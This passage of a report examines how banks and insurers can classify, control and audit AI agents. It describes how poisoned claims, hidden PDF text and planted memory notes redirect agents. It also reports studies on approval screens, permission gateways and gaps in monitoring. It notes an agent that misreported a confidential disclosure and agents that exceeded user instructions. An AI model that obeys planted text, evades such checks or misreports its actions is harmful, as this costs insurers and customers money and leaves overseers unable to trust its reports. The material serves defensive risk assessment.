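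The developers ran these tests themselves. When they tuned attacks against RATION in DTap's telecom tasks, up to 15.7% succeeded, compared with 6.4% of the original attacks. Most of the successful attacks used altered tool descriptions, and restoring the genuine descriptions lowered the success rate to 1.2%.

An insurer would have to adapt RATION. The claims agent has no user who states a spending limit for each claim, so the insurer would need to write the limits itself. RATION also restarts its count with every task. If a fraudster filed 50 poisoned claims, each would be counted separately, and only a limit across all claims would stop him.

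### How often people catch bad actions

Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person who sees a dangerous tool call will refuse it. Studies of real people suggest otherwise.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests, each using one of four displays. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what went into the file.

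| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

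More information clearly helped, but the study was small, so the last display's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people with either of these displays approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

Half the requests in the study were harmful. If only 10 of 10,000 proposed payments were bad, as in the earlier detector example, handlers with the best display would stop about 8 of them but also refuse about 1,400 good ones, so they would soon learn to approve nearly everything.

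People are worse at noticing an attack when they rely on what the agent tells them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did ordinary work with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV influenced the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that anything was wrong, and experts did worse than others in some scenarios. The participants were trying to finish a task and nobody had asked them to look for attacks, but a claims handler who works from an agent's proposal is in much the same position.

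In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people program with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. The participants readily found mistakes that caused a visible failure but often missed those that passed the automatic checks, yet they remained confident. A poisoned claim within the payment limit and with a valid account number would also pass automatic checks.

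**Volume and time pressure.** In interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues heard that people check less when they are in a hurry and after the agent has been right several times. The approval screen can make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a firm should treat attention as a limited budget. Its example is illustrative but fits the reports: a reviewer can read every request when there are five a day, but not when there are 500.

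Having users set permission rules in advance doesn't necessarily work better than having them review every action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action stopped 59.6% of the overreaching ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision. The share was about 20 percentage points lower among people who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They had mostly chosen "ask", and when the agent asked, they usually said yes. For example, 15 of the 23 people asked let it read bank transactions that the task didn't require.

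Monitoring an agent and requiring approval for its actions may also protect a firm less in combination than it expects. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), software developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely. An insurer that uses both a monitoring dashboard and an approval step should test them together.

### What a reviewer needs

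A reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the agent. In Baek and colleagues' tests, an agent sent a customer her confidential risk flags and then reported that it hadn't. Hossain and colleagues recommend that an approval screen repeat the original restriction word for word and take the details of the action from the system that will carry it out. They also recommend that the screen state the combined effect of the steps so far and link each statement to its evidence. For the claims agent, the screen should also show the PDF page as a person sees it next to the text the software extracted from it, which would expose the white text.

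The claims handler who reviews an agent's actions must also be able to refuse them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes many agents that offer only "allow" and "deny", and others that let the reviewer edit the action or send comments. Editing suits claims because the handler can correct an amount from 1,950 euros to 150 without rejecting an honest customer's claim. But if her manager measures her by the number of claims she closes, every refusal counts against her, whichever options the agent offers.

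At Hossain and colleagues' median of 33 seconds each, 400 approvals also take almost four hours. That includes only reading a prepared summary and deciding, and calling a repair shop takes longer. Li and colleagues found that warnings work best when they interrupt people and are easy to verify, so the screen should put a way to check the warning next to it.

In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. An insurer can measure its handlers' accuracy directly, rather than infer it from their speed or confidence, by mixing known bad proposals into the queue and counting how many they stop.

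JPMorgan Chase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, describes controls the bank is building for more advanced future agents. The bank would prohibit some actions outright and require approval by one or two people for others, depending on their consequences and whether they are reversible. It acknowledges that human review has "practical limits" with agents and wants automatic controls alongside it. It also recommends studying patterns of approvals and overrides to detect rubber-stamping.

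JPMorgan Chase gives no results, and it asks the Board not to require the same controls for every agent. Checking for rubber-stamping is a good idea, but a high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of it. If 99.9% of proposals are sound, careful and careless handlers will both approve nearly all of them, so only their decisions on the known bad proposals would show the difference.

### The claims agent after each control

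The table keeps the earlier assumptions of 30 claims an hour, up to 2,000 euros each, and four hours before anyone notices a problem.

| Control | Property gone | Properties left | Largest loss of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | All three | 240,000 euros |
| Separate reader that passes on only typed fields | Untrusted input, for the part that pays | Sensitive access, outbound action | 240,000 euros, through false amounts |
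| Payee fixed to the account on the policy; 500 euros per claim and 40 claims a day | None | All three | 20,000 euros |
| At most one payment per claim | None | All three | 240,000 euros, because each claim has its own counter |
| A handler approves each payment | None | All three | 240,000 euros, if the handler approves everything |
| A handler makes each payment, and the agent has no payment tool | Outbound action | Untrusted input, sensitive access | None by the agent alone; 240,000 euros if the handler copies every proposal |
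| Separate reader, fixed payee and daily cap | Untrusted input, for the part that pays | Sensitive access, outbound action | 20,000 euros |

A different control lowers the agent's class under each of the two main methods. Separation lets the agent pass the combination test but doesn't reduce the largest loss, so the agent's consequence tier should stay the same. The cap cuts that loss by more than 90%, but the agent still fails the combination test. An insurer that wants a lower class under both methods needs both controls.

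Human approval is a harder reason to accept for lowering an agent's class. Meta's rule accepts it, but if handlers did only as well as the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study, between a quarter and a half of the bad payments would go through. Having a handler make the payments herself is little better if she copies the agent's figures without checking them. In both cases, the insurer should leave the class unchanged and record the approval step as lowering the residual risk by as much as the insurer's own tests support.

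Handlers can check each claim more thoroughly if the other controls reduce the number they have to approve. With a cap of 500 euros, the agent would pay small claims without approval and pass larger ones to a handler. If one claim in ten exceeds the cap, a handler gets three an hour instead of 30 and has 20 minutes for each, enough time to open the invoice and call the repair shop.

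## Does a class hold when agents are connected or change?

Having a separate model read claimants' documents protects the insurer only while that model passes on narrowly defined fields. If it passes on a written summary, the summary can include the claimant's own words. A firm that approves each agent on a separate form may not notice this.

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) argues that components which each pass their own checks can still produce an unacceptable result together. All three researchers work at Santander's AI lab. Firms still have good reasons to approve agents one at a time. Each agent has an owner who can answer for it and a login whose entitlements a reviewer can look up, whereas a map of every connection in a bank is never finished.

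### A chain of three agents

Suppose the insurer divides its claims work among three agents, each with its own context window.

| Agent | What it reads | What it does | Properties on its own form | Properties once text travels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Claimants' emails | Writes a summary | Untrusted input | Untrusted input |
| Assessor | The summary; policy records | Recommends an amount | Sensitive access | Untrusted input, sensitive access |
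| Payer | The recommendation | Pays claims | Sensitive access, outbound action | All three |

No agent has all three properties on its own form, because the reviewers treated the summary and the recommendation as the insurer's own text. An attack could go like this:

1. A claimant writes that the insurer's inspector came on Tuesday and approved 1,950 euros. No inspector came.
2. The reader's summary states: "Inspector approved 1,950 euros on Tuesday."
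3. The assessor finds that the policy covers the damage and recommends 1,950 euros.
4. The payer pays.

The email contains no command, so a filter that looks for instructions has little to detect. The summary also omits the one useful warning, that the claimant was the source. Meta's rule applies within a session, and each of these three sessions satisfies a literal reading of it.

A single agent can combine the properties across sessions through its memory. For example, on Monday an agent with no access to records or payments reads claimants' emails and saves a note that invoices from a certain repair shop no longer need checking. On Thursday, in a new session with no emails, it reads its notes, opens policy records and pays that shop's invoices. The note should have stayed marked as untrusted input, because an outsider could have caused the agent to write it.

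### Marking the paths

The reviewer therefore has to mark properties over every path by which data can flow. For each outbound action a, the reviewer combines its own marks, m(a), with those of every source x₁, x₂ and so on whose data can reach it, through however many agents, files and notes:

**M(a) = m(a) ∪ m(x₁) ∪ m(x₂) ∪ …**

The path fails if M(a) contains all three properties. A link stops carrying the untrusted-input mark only if, like the typed fields in the earlier design, it is too narrow to hold an instruction or a false story.

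Three of the four illustrative agents passed the combination test, but one new connection could change each result.

| Agent | New connection | Property the path gains |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarding agent | Another agent reads its notes and emails other banks about suspected fraud | Outbound action |
| Payment-run agent | The public-enquiries agent saves suppliers' questions in a folder it reads | Untrusted input |
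| Public-enquiries agent | It can ask a customer-service agent for account details | Sensitive access |

A drawback of the rule is that a strict reviewer would fail nearly everything, because outsiders' text eventually reaches almost every system in a bank. The bank can reduce this problem by narrowing links to coded fields, but these lose details that staff sometimes need. It can use the consequence tiers to decide which of the paths that still fail to fix first.

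### Permissions that shrink along the chain

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes software that enforces a similar rule while the agents work. It assumes an attacker who can plant text in anything the agents read, take over one agent or tool server completely, and watch which requests succeed. The attacker can't tamper with the software that checks permissions, forge its signatures, or work across sessions.

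A signed record of the task's limits travels along the chain. When one agent delegates work to another, the software combines their scopes:

**scope₁ ⊓ scope₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)**

R is the set of resources, A the types of action, D the classes of data and X the forbidden combinations of actions. The second agent can do only what both scopes allow, and it inherits every ban. Whatever the first agent has already used of the task's limits, such as the limit on irreversible actions, also counts toward the second agent's limits.

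Before each action, a gateway outside the model checks that:

- the agent has a verified identity in the chain;
- the action is within scope and budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions;
- the request belongs to this task and this version of the policy;
- someone has approved this exact action, if its impact is high;
- the log is working;
- the action fits the purpose declared at the start.

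If the insurer forbids reading confidential records and then sending an external message, the ban holds even when one agent reads and another sends.

To test the gateway without relying on the model's judgement, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo tasks after the agent's first legitimate step. Attacks that sent out data or money succeeded 75–100% of the time without the gateway, depending on the domain, and never with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated records or bookings. In banking, the gateway also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, from 68.8% to 58.8% if a simulated person granted approvals and to 50.0% if nobody did.

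The protection depends on a complete list of bans. On InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 attacks, the full list stopped all data theft, but removing one banned pair of actions from it let 39.9% of the thefts through. Attacks that needed only one permitted action still succeeded 60.4% of the time, because the gateway doesn't check details such as the amount of a payment.

This is a serious gap for the claims chain, whose job is to read claimants' text and then pay. The insurer can't ban that combination, and a payment for a false amount looks like any other. The gateway also loses its record of past actions when a new session starts. In Muruaga's own tests, an attack that read data in one session and sent it in another got through, as expected, and the Monday note could work the same way. All the tests used synthetic tasks, so they don't show how well a bank could write its own list of bans.

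### Composite actions and agent platforms

Hsu and colleagues' Agent Reliability Profile addresses chains of agents, which can together carry out an action that none could perform alone. For example, one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. The Profile for the whole system must record this combined action, the control points along the chain, who may delegate what, and how credentials pass between agents. The firm must also test the system as a whole. This largely answers the criticism of approving agents one by one, provided that the firm recognises the three agents as one system.

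Recognising the system is harder when staff build agents themselves. BNY reports that 20,000 employees build agents on its Eliza platform, and on such platforms an agent's tools may vary from session to session. Hsu and colleagues propose a separate Profile for the platform, which sets a ceiling on every agent built there. Software must enforce a maximum level of autonomy, make actions outside a stated set unavailable, prevent each session from accessing data it has no permission to use, and record each session's actual permissions. If any agent exceeds the ceiling, the claim that the platform enforces it is false, and every Profile that relies on that claim becomes void.

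The ceiling saves a bank from testing thousands of agents in full, but because it applies to each session separately, it doesn't necessarily limit what two sessions can do together. If the platform lets one agent read customers' emails and another make payments, both may stay below the ceiling while a shared file connects them. The bank would still have to trace the paths between its agents. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that a defective platform claim undermines every Profile that depends on it, and that nobody yet knows how to attack-test so many agents well.

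### Failures that need no attacker

Chains can also fail without planted text. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues distinguish six ways a chain can fail even when each local check passes. The examples here adapt theirs to banks and insurers.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Each credit agent follows its rules, but approval rates differ widely between groups |
| Interaction | Pricing agents learn to keep prices high together |
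| Shared environment | Several agents react to the same fraud signal and exclude the same customers |
| Information between agents | Shared memory exposes one customer's records to an agent serving another |
| Permissions | Valid permissions combine into a payment that nobody authorised |
| Accountability | No owner can explain or answer for the joint result |

The paper illustrates the first type with a simulation of 200 credit components and two equally creditworthy groups of applicants. One group has thin credit files, so the components' estimates for it are less certain, and each component lowers applicants' scores for uncertainty. Every component treats applicants with the same score alike and passes its local check. Yet the gap in approval rates between the groups grows from 5 to 41 percentage points as the components respond to a shared signal about losses.

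The simulation shows that passing local checks is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about connections, because a single component that marked down thin files would also produce a gap that its local check missed. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues chose the parameters themselves and make no claim about real lending.

Their practical advice is more directly useful for security. They want firms to keep a dependency graph that records delegation and messages between agents, along with shared memory, models, data and tools. A reviewer could use this graph to find the paths that the marking rule refers to.

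### Agents that share a model

Two agents can fail together even if no data passes between them. Nagaraj and Lee argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (August 2026) that a bad update or universal injection can affect every agent built on the same model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

Suppose a bank has 100 agents, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If they fail independently, the bank can expect about one failure a month and almost never ten in the same month. If all the failures come from an AI model the agents share, all 100 fail together in about one month out of 100, and none fail in the other months. The average number of failures is the same, but in the second case the bank needs enough staff to take over all the agents' work at once. Nagaraj and Lee prove, under their model's assumptions,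 that this shared part of the risk doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows.

Failures can also spread between agents. If each compromised agent compromises R others on average, and R is below 1, a single compromise leads to about 1 / (1 − R) compromised agents in total, or five if R is 0.8. If R is above 1, the compromise can reach a large share of the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee add that a compromised agent can persuade others through ordinary messages as well as through shared tools and credentials. Under their conditions, the R values for the two routes add together, so a bank that measured 0.6 for the technical route and ignored another 0.6 for persuasion would think itself safe when R was actually 1.2.

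The argument depends on the strong assumption that a common shock hits every exposed agent at the same moment, and all its numbers are illustrative. The conclusion that only prevention works against irreversible harm also depends on review being unable to stop a harmful action before it happens. That conclusion is weaker where review can sometimes stop the action.

The finance tests also showed that the framework around a model affects how often attacks succeed, so text that works against one agent may not work against another with the same model. A bank could spread its agents over several models, but the tests found large differences between models, so this could put half the agents on a much more vulnerable one.

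A less demanding step is to classify shared components as well as agents. Nagaraj and Lee propose listing base models, prompt templates, tool definitions and the document collections that agents search as separate inventory items, each with its own version history and independent review. The bank could then add up the largest possible loss from each agent that depends on an item and use the total to decide how deeply to review that item. A prompt template used by 40 low-tier agents may deserve more scrutiny than any one of those agents.

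### Changes that reopen a classification

A class describes the agent that the reviewer saw. Hsu and colleagues would normally void a Profile when an agent enters a new domain, gains a more consequential type of action, loses a critical control or gets new routes for delegation. A change of model that can alter tested behaviour has the same effect. For a security class, the insurer could use triggers like these:

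| Change | Example | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor replaces the version behind the agent | Attack success rates and residual risk |
| Tool | The agent gets a web lookup | All three properties |
| Credential | A shared login gains access to a second claims system | Sensitive access, outbound action and the largest loss |
| Prompt | A manager tells the agent to settle urgent claims without a second check | Autonomy and residual risk |
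| Data source | A coded field becomes free text | Untrusted input, on every path that uses the field |
| Connection or memory | Another agent starts reading the agent's notes | The whole path |
| Limit | The maximum payment rises from 500 to 2,000 euros | The consequence tier |

A new model doesn't usually change the three properties, so the insurer can keep the combination-test result and repeat only the attack tests. If the insurer only rewords a greeting in the prompt, it doesn't need to repeat either kind of test. If every change required both, staff would face so many reviews that they would start to approve them without thinking.

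A fixed yearly review misses most of these changes. Suppose the insurer approves the payment-run agent in January and someone connects a supplier mailbox in March. The agent then runs with all three properties for ten months before the next review. If someone disconnects the mailbox in December, the reviewer in January sees the same agent as a year earlier and does not learn that it was exposed.

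A change triggers a review only if someone notices it. A vendor may update a model without notice, and the team that turns a coded field into free text may not know which agents read it. An agent may also need a new class even when its settings haven't changed. For example, if the settings require a person to approve every material action but the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would reclassify the agent as working without step-by-step approval.

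They also suggest reversing the default, so that a Profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone confirms it with fresh information. For a bank with thousands of agents, this is realistic only if software compares the current settings with the approved ones and refers any differences to a person. The insurer would still need the yearly review to look for undeclared links.

### Agents that belong to customers

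A bank can't keep a change log for an agent it doesn't run. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said on 13 October 2026 that the bank blocks outside AI agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, *You don't want rogue agents*, Fortune, 2026). A spokeswoman told CNBC that letting third parties log in with customers' credentials isn't safe, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*.

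Other firms set similar limits. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions but allows limited read-only access through approved providers. The broker Charles Schwab is building a connection that would let agents look up balances but not move money.

The evidence of actual harm is thin. Axios reported that some agents seemed to go beyond their users' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Banks also have a commercial reason for caution, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*,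 because an agent could move customers' idle cash to higher-interest accounts elsewhere. The security concern is still sound, because a bank cannot inspect the model, prompt or memory of a customer's assistant.

The bank can instead classify the connection it offers by what that connection allows the agent to do. It should assume that the agent reads strangers' text and can send data elsewhere, since many personal assistants browse the web and fill in forms.

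| Connection | What an attacker who controls the agent could do |
|---|---|
| The customer's password | Everything the customer can do online, while looking like the customer |
| Read-only access | Read the permitted data and send it elsewhere, but make no payments |
| A mandate with fixed payees and limits | Make unwanted payments, but only to those payees and within the limits |

Read-only access therefore protects money better than privacy. JPMorgan Chase lets agents read some data, such as balances, through intermediaries like Plaid, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Once an agent has the data, the bank can't stop a planted instruction from making the agent pass it on.

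ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026) quotes Theo Wasserberg, an executive at the fintech company Embat, who proposes digital mandates modelled on those that companies give their staff. A mandate would define what the agent may see and do, with dual approvals and a record of who authorised what. This would cap each customer's loss, but many customers may use the same assistant. If one planted web page misled 50,000 copies, each with a limit of 500 euros, the total loss could reach 25 million euros. The bank would therefore also need a limit across all customers of the same assistant, and to apply it, the bank would have to identify the assistant behind each request.

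Hsu and colleagues describe "know-your-agent" efforts, in which a verifiable credential shows which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. The credential remains valid after a prompt injection, so holding one shouldn't put the agent in a lower risk class. For the same reason, a bank's own agents should treat messages from a customer's agent as untrusted input even when a credential identifies it. Blocking logins doesn't keep such messages out, since Axios reported that some agents had contacted banks' call centres.

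## What can an auditor or supervisor verify?

A risk class depends on facts about the agent, and the department that supplied them may be wrong. Suppose the department reports that the insurer's improved claims agent has a separate reader that passes only typed fields to the part that pays, that money can go only to the account on the policy, and that a handler approves any claim above 500 euros. Based on that form, the agent passes the combination test and belongs in a lower consequence tier. But the class is wrong if the payment system still accepts 2,000 euros without approval, or if somebody has added a free-text field to the reader's form.

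An auditor can check most of these facts directly, because they concern permissions, connections and records. She can verify how the model behaved in tests and what it could do if it obeyed a planted instruction, but not that it will never obey one. In Hsu and colleagues' terms, her checks distinguish a Verified Profile from one that the firm has only asserted.

### What supervisors ask

US examiners were asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June 2026, according to three unnamed sources in a Reuters report published by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The OCC and the Federal Reserve wanted banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identification and sanctions screening. They asked whether tools could reach or infer data beyond their authorised limits, whether the bank had a kill switch, and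 who had authority to intervene. They also asked whether the bank could leave a vendor after a safety breach.

Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October US regulators were asking how banks limit, monitor and approve agents' actions, and whether they can track and audit agents' decisions. Supervisors also wanted euro zone banks to be able to switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One source said some firms still had significant gaps. In July, the European Central Bank had told lenders to produce plans against AI-enabled cyber threats by the end of October.

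US regulators were still gathering information in June and October and had not told banks what to do. The OCC's November framework covers similar topics but sets no enforceable standards. A bank can answer many of these questions with a policy document, and it can easily say it has a kill switch if nobody has to use it.

According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, state bank examiners could ask a firm that reports no AI for its software and vendor inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent platform changes. The firm keeps these records for other purposes, so they can reveal AI that a vendor added in a routine update.

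US states regulate insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement gives examiners four optional sets of questions: on the extent of AI use, on governance, on high-risk systems and on data (Fenwick, *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*). The supplement had a different name until the summer of 2026 (NAIC, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group Meeting Summary Report*, 2026).

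Twelve states began piloting the NAIC's AI evaluation tool in March 2026. Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups had heavily criticised the tool before then and that regulators expected ten insurers to take part. The states used the tool in examinations of insurers' finances and treatment of customers, among other inquiries. They don't appear to have published figures on their findings, but Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* says the August draft reflects feedback from the pilot.

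A presentation at the commissioners' August meeting proposed judging an AI use partly by whether the insurer can reconstruct and explain the system's actions, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026). Hsu and colleagues keep the strength of evidence separate from danger. One reason to combine them here is that an insurer that can't tell which claims a faulty agent handled will take longer to limit the damage.

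The November draft, version 7.0, includes questions on whether human reviewers have real authority and ever use it. It suggests measures such as how often they override or escalate a decision. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that the draft also pairs questions with requests for documents, so examiners can check what management tells them. But the commissioners' working group declined to adopt the formal standards of evidence that several commenters proposed, and it dropped a separate question on agentic AI. Examiners must still decide for themselves how much proof is enough, using existing handbooks as a guide.

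### An audit of the claims agent

No supervisor prescribes the following audit. It combines the examiners' questions with controls and failures that researchers have described.

1. **Compare the inventory with live credentials.** The auditor exports every account, key and token that the insurer has issued to the agent and compares them with the inventory. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, report that access reviews at a consumer lender found agents' accounts with permissions that no role justified. The lender's access system assumed human employees with defined duties. The claims agent fails this step if it has a credential missing from the inventory or an entitlement that its owner can't justify.

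2. **Work out the three properties from live settings.** The auditor ignores the design document. Database permissions show her the agent's sensitive access, while write permissions and the rules for outgoing network traffic show its outbound actions. For untrusted input, she checks who can write to each source. She then uses the agent's own credentials to try forbidden actions, such as opening an unrelated medical file or paying 501 euros into a test account without approval. The agent fails if any attempt succeeds, or if she finds a property that the approved class leaves out.

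3. **Follow one outside document.** The auditor submits a test claim whose invoice contains an invented phrase, then searches for the phrase in every connected system's prompts, notes and messages. A model may paraphrase the text, so she also follows the data connections from the reader to every action they could influence. It is a failure if free text from the invoice reaches the part that pays, or if the path leads to an action missing from the insurer's own map.

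4. **Attack the agent in the insurer's environment.** The law firm Polsinelli advises banks to test their controls against instructions embedded in what an agent reads, according to PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI*. The auditor uses a copy of the deployment with the same model, settings and permissions but dummy accounts. One payment to the wrong account is a failure, because fixed software should make it impossible. For false amounts within the limit, she compares the attack success rate with the one behind the residual rating. If the insurer assumed 1% and 12 of 300 attacks succeed, the rating is too low.

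5. **Sample the approvals.** The auditor checks how often handlers refuse or change a proposal and how long they take, and she adds known bad proposals to their queue. The control fails if handlers catch fewer than the residual rating assumes or have no authority to refuse. She needs a reasonably large sample, since catching 8 of 10 bad proposals is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

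6. **Rebuild one decision from its logs.** The auditor, not the claims department, picks a claim from several months ago. Starting with only the claim number, staff must produce the documents the agent read, the extracted fields, the model and policy versions, the tool calls and any approval. A missing link is a failure, and so is a difference between the rebuilt reasons and those the claimant received.

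7. **Revoke the agent's access and time it.** At a moment the claims team doesn't know in advance, an authorised employee cancels the agent's credentials. Some systems accept a token until it expires, so the agent may keep working for a while. At 30 claims an hour, ten minutes allows five more payments, or 2,500 euros at the new limit. The test fails if the agent acts for longer than the insurer's loss estimate assumes, or if nobody on duty has the authority to stop it. The insurer should also test the restart, because an agent that has lost track of its work could pay a claim twice.

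Until the insurer fixes a failed control, it should classify the agent as if that control didn't exist. An agent that can pay 2,000 euros without approval belongs in the tier for 2,000 euros, even if its approved limit is 500 euros.

The other three agents passed the combination test, but each pass depended on a factual claim that an auditor could try to refute.

| Agent | Claim behind its class | Test that could refute it |
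|---|---|---|
| Onboarding agent | An employee checks the applicant again before the account opens | Have the agent accept a fictitious applicant and see whether an account opens without that check |
| Payment-run agent | No outsider wrote any text in its files | Send an invoice from a test supplier and search the agent's prompts for its wording |
| Public-enquiries agent | It sees only the email it is answering | Ask it from a new address about an earlier test email |

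The hardest claim to prove is that the payment-run agent's files contain no text written by suppliers. One sentence from a supplier would disprove it, but an auditor who finds none may have missed a folder.

### The duty to give accurate reasons

US lenders have a legal reason to be able to reconstruct their decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific reasons. These must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as Guda and colleagues quote the regulation.

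In a 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that use AI not to pick reasons for an adverse credit decision from a sample form unless those reasons matched the factors the system had used. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, but Regulation B still contains the requirement, which the Bureau's 2026 amendments left unchanged.

Because of this duty, an injection can put a lender in breach of the law even if nobody steals anything. Suppose a former landlord hides a sentence in a reference letter that tells a lending agent to refuse the applicant. The agent refuses, and the lender writes to tell the applicant that her income is too low. That reason is false, and the lender may never discover this unless it can trace the refusal to the letter.

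Tracing is harder when one agent retrieves documents, another assesses them and a third combines the results. Guda and colleagues had to record the messages between agents, because records of the separate model calls didn't show which document had contributed which factor.

The US duty covers credit, so it doesn't apply to the insurer's claims agent. In the EU, firms that use high-risk AI, such as credit scoring, will have to keep the logs it generates automatically for at least six months. A lender that deletes them as soon as the law allows won't be able to reconstruct how it refused an application if an examiner asks in the seventh month.

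### A customer-identification system in production

Guda and colleagues describe a system they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. It does much the same work as the onboarding agent. Before they deployed it, staff and fixed rules handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took roughly two to three days.

In the new system, software first extracts the required fields from an applicant's documents and removes personal details or replaces them with placeholders. Only these fields reach the language model, which an outside company may run. A coordinating agent then directs four others, in a fixed order, to check the identity documents, retrieve credit-bureau data, find the applicable policy on bank transfers, and decide whether the applicant needs further checks. The system recommends passing, referring or rejecting the applicant, and a person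 handles the referrals.

The paper sets out five "control invariants", conditions that must hold in every case.

| Invariant | What must hold |
|---|---|
| C1, case-bound continuity | Every tool call, policy lookup, model call and decision carries the same case number |
| C2, least-privilege tool access | The agent uses only tools that its role and workflow allow |
| C3, current-policy grounding | Every policy lookup returns a version that is approved and in force |
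| C4, inference-boundary redaction | Only structured fields without personal details reach the model |
| C5, decision-evidence reconstruction | The case number is enough to recover the tools, policy, redaction record and factors behind the decision |

**What the theorem proves.** Before a decision takes effect, a program collects all the events logged under the case number. It looks for gaps in their numbering, missing policy or redaction records, and violations of the other conditions. It then labels the record COMPLETE, INCOMPLETE or FAILED. Guda and colleagues prove that

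**COMPLETE ⇔ C1 and C2 and C3 and C4 and C5**

In one direction, if all five conditions hold, none of the program's checks raises an objection. In the other, if any condition fails, at least one check does, and the case goes to a person. The theorem depends on five assumptions:

- every tool call and model call passes through the controls;
- the log has a field for everything the program checks;
- the role assignments, policy labels and detector of personal details are correct;
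- the extraction and redaction software runs where the law allows the data to be;
- nobody can alter or delete log entries.

The theorem's guarantee depends mostly on these assumptions. If a developer's script calls a tool directly, the log doesn't record the call, and the program can still label the case COMPLETE. Guda and colleagues call such bypasses the dominant practical failure. They also stress that a perfectly recorded decision can be wrong. The theorem is still useful to an auditor because she can test each assumption. For example, she can compare the tools' own records with the case log and look for calls that appear in only one of them.

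Guda and colleagues use the term **bounded residual** for the part of an attack surface that a control reduces but doesn't eliminate. In their system, an attacker can no longer send the model a page of instructions, but he may still get a crafted value into a permitted field. They propose comparing the factors behind each decision with those the policy requires. This would expose an injection that pushed the decision away from the policy, but not one whose result the policy allows. For the claims agent, the comparison would expose a planted bank account but not an inflated repair bill of 450 euros, which would look like any other claim.

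From a bounded residual, an auditor learns which route remains open and can direct her own attacks there. An attack success rate is only an estimate of how often attacks get through.

About four in five cases now finish automatically on the same day. The rest go to human review and finish within a week. Guda and colleagues don't give a median time for the reviewed cases, so these applicants may wait longer than before. The lender's records are confidential, and no outsider has confirmed the results. The published code runs on invented data and is not the production system.

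The paper is more persuasive about what went wrong, since developers have little reason to invent failures in their own system. The first failure came from an outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agent kept demanding it from them because the new policy document was still waiting for a person to approve it. Internal audit noticed the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed.

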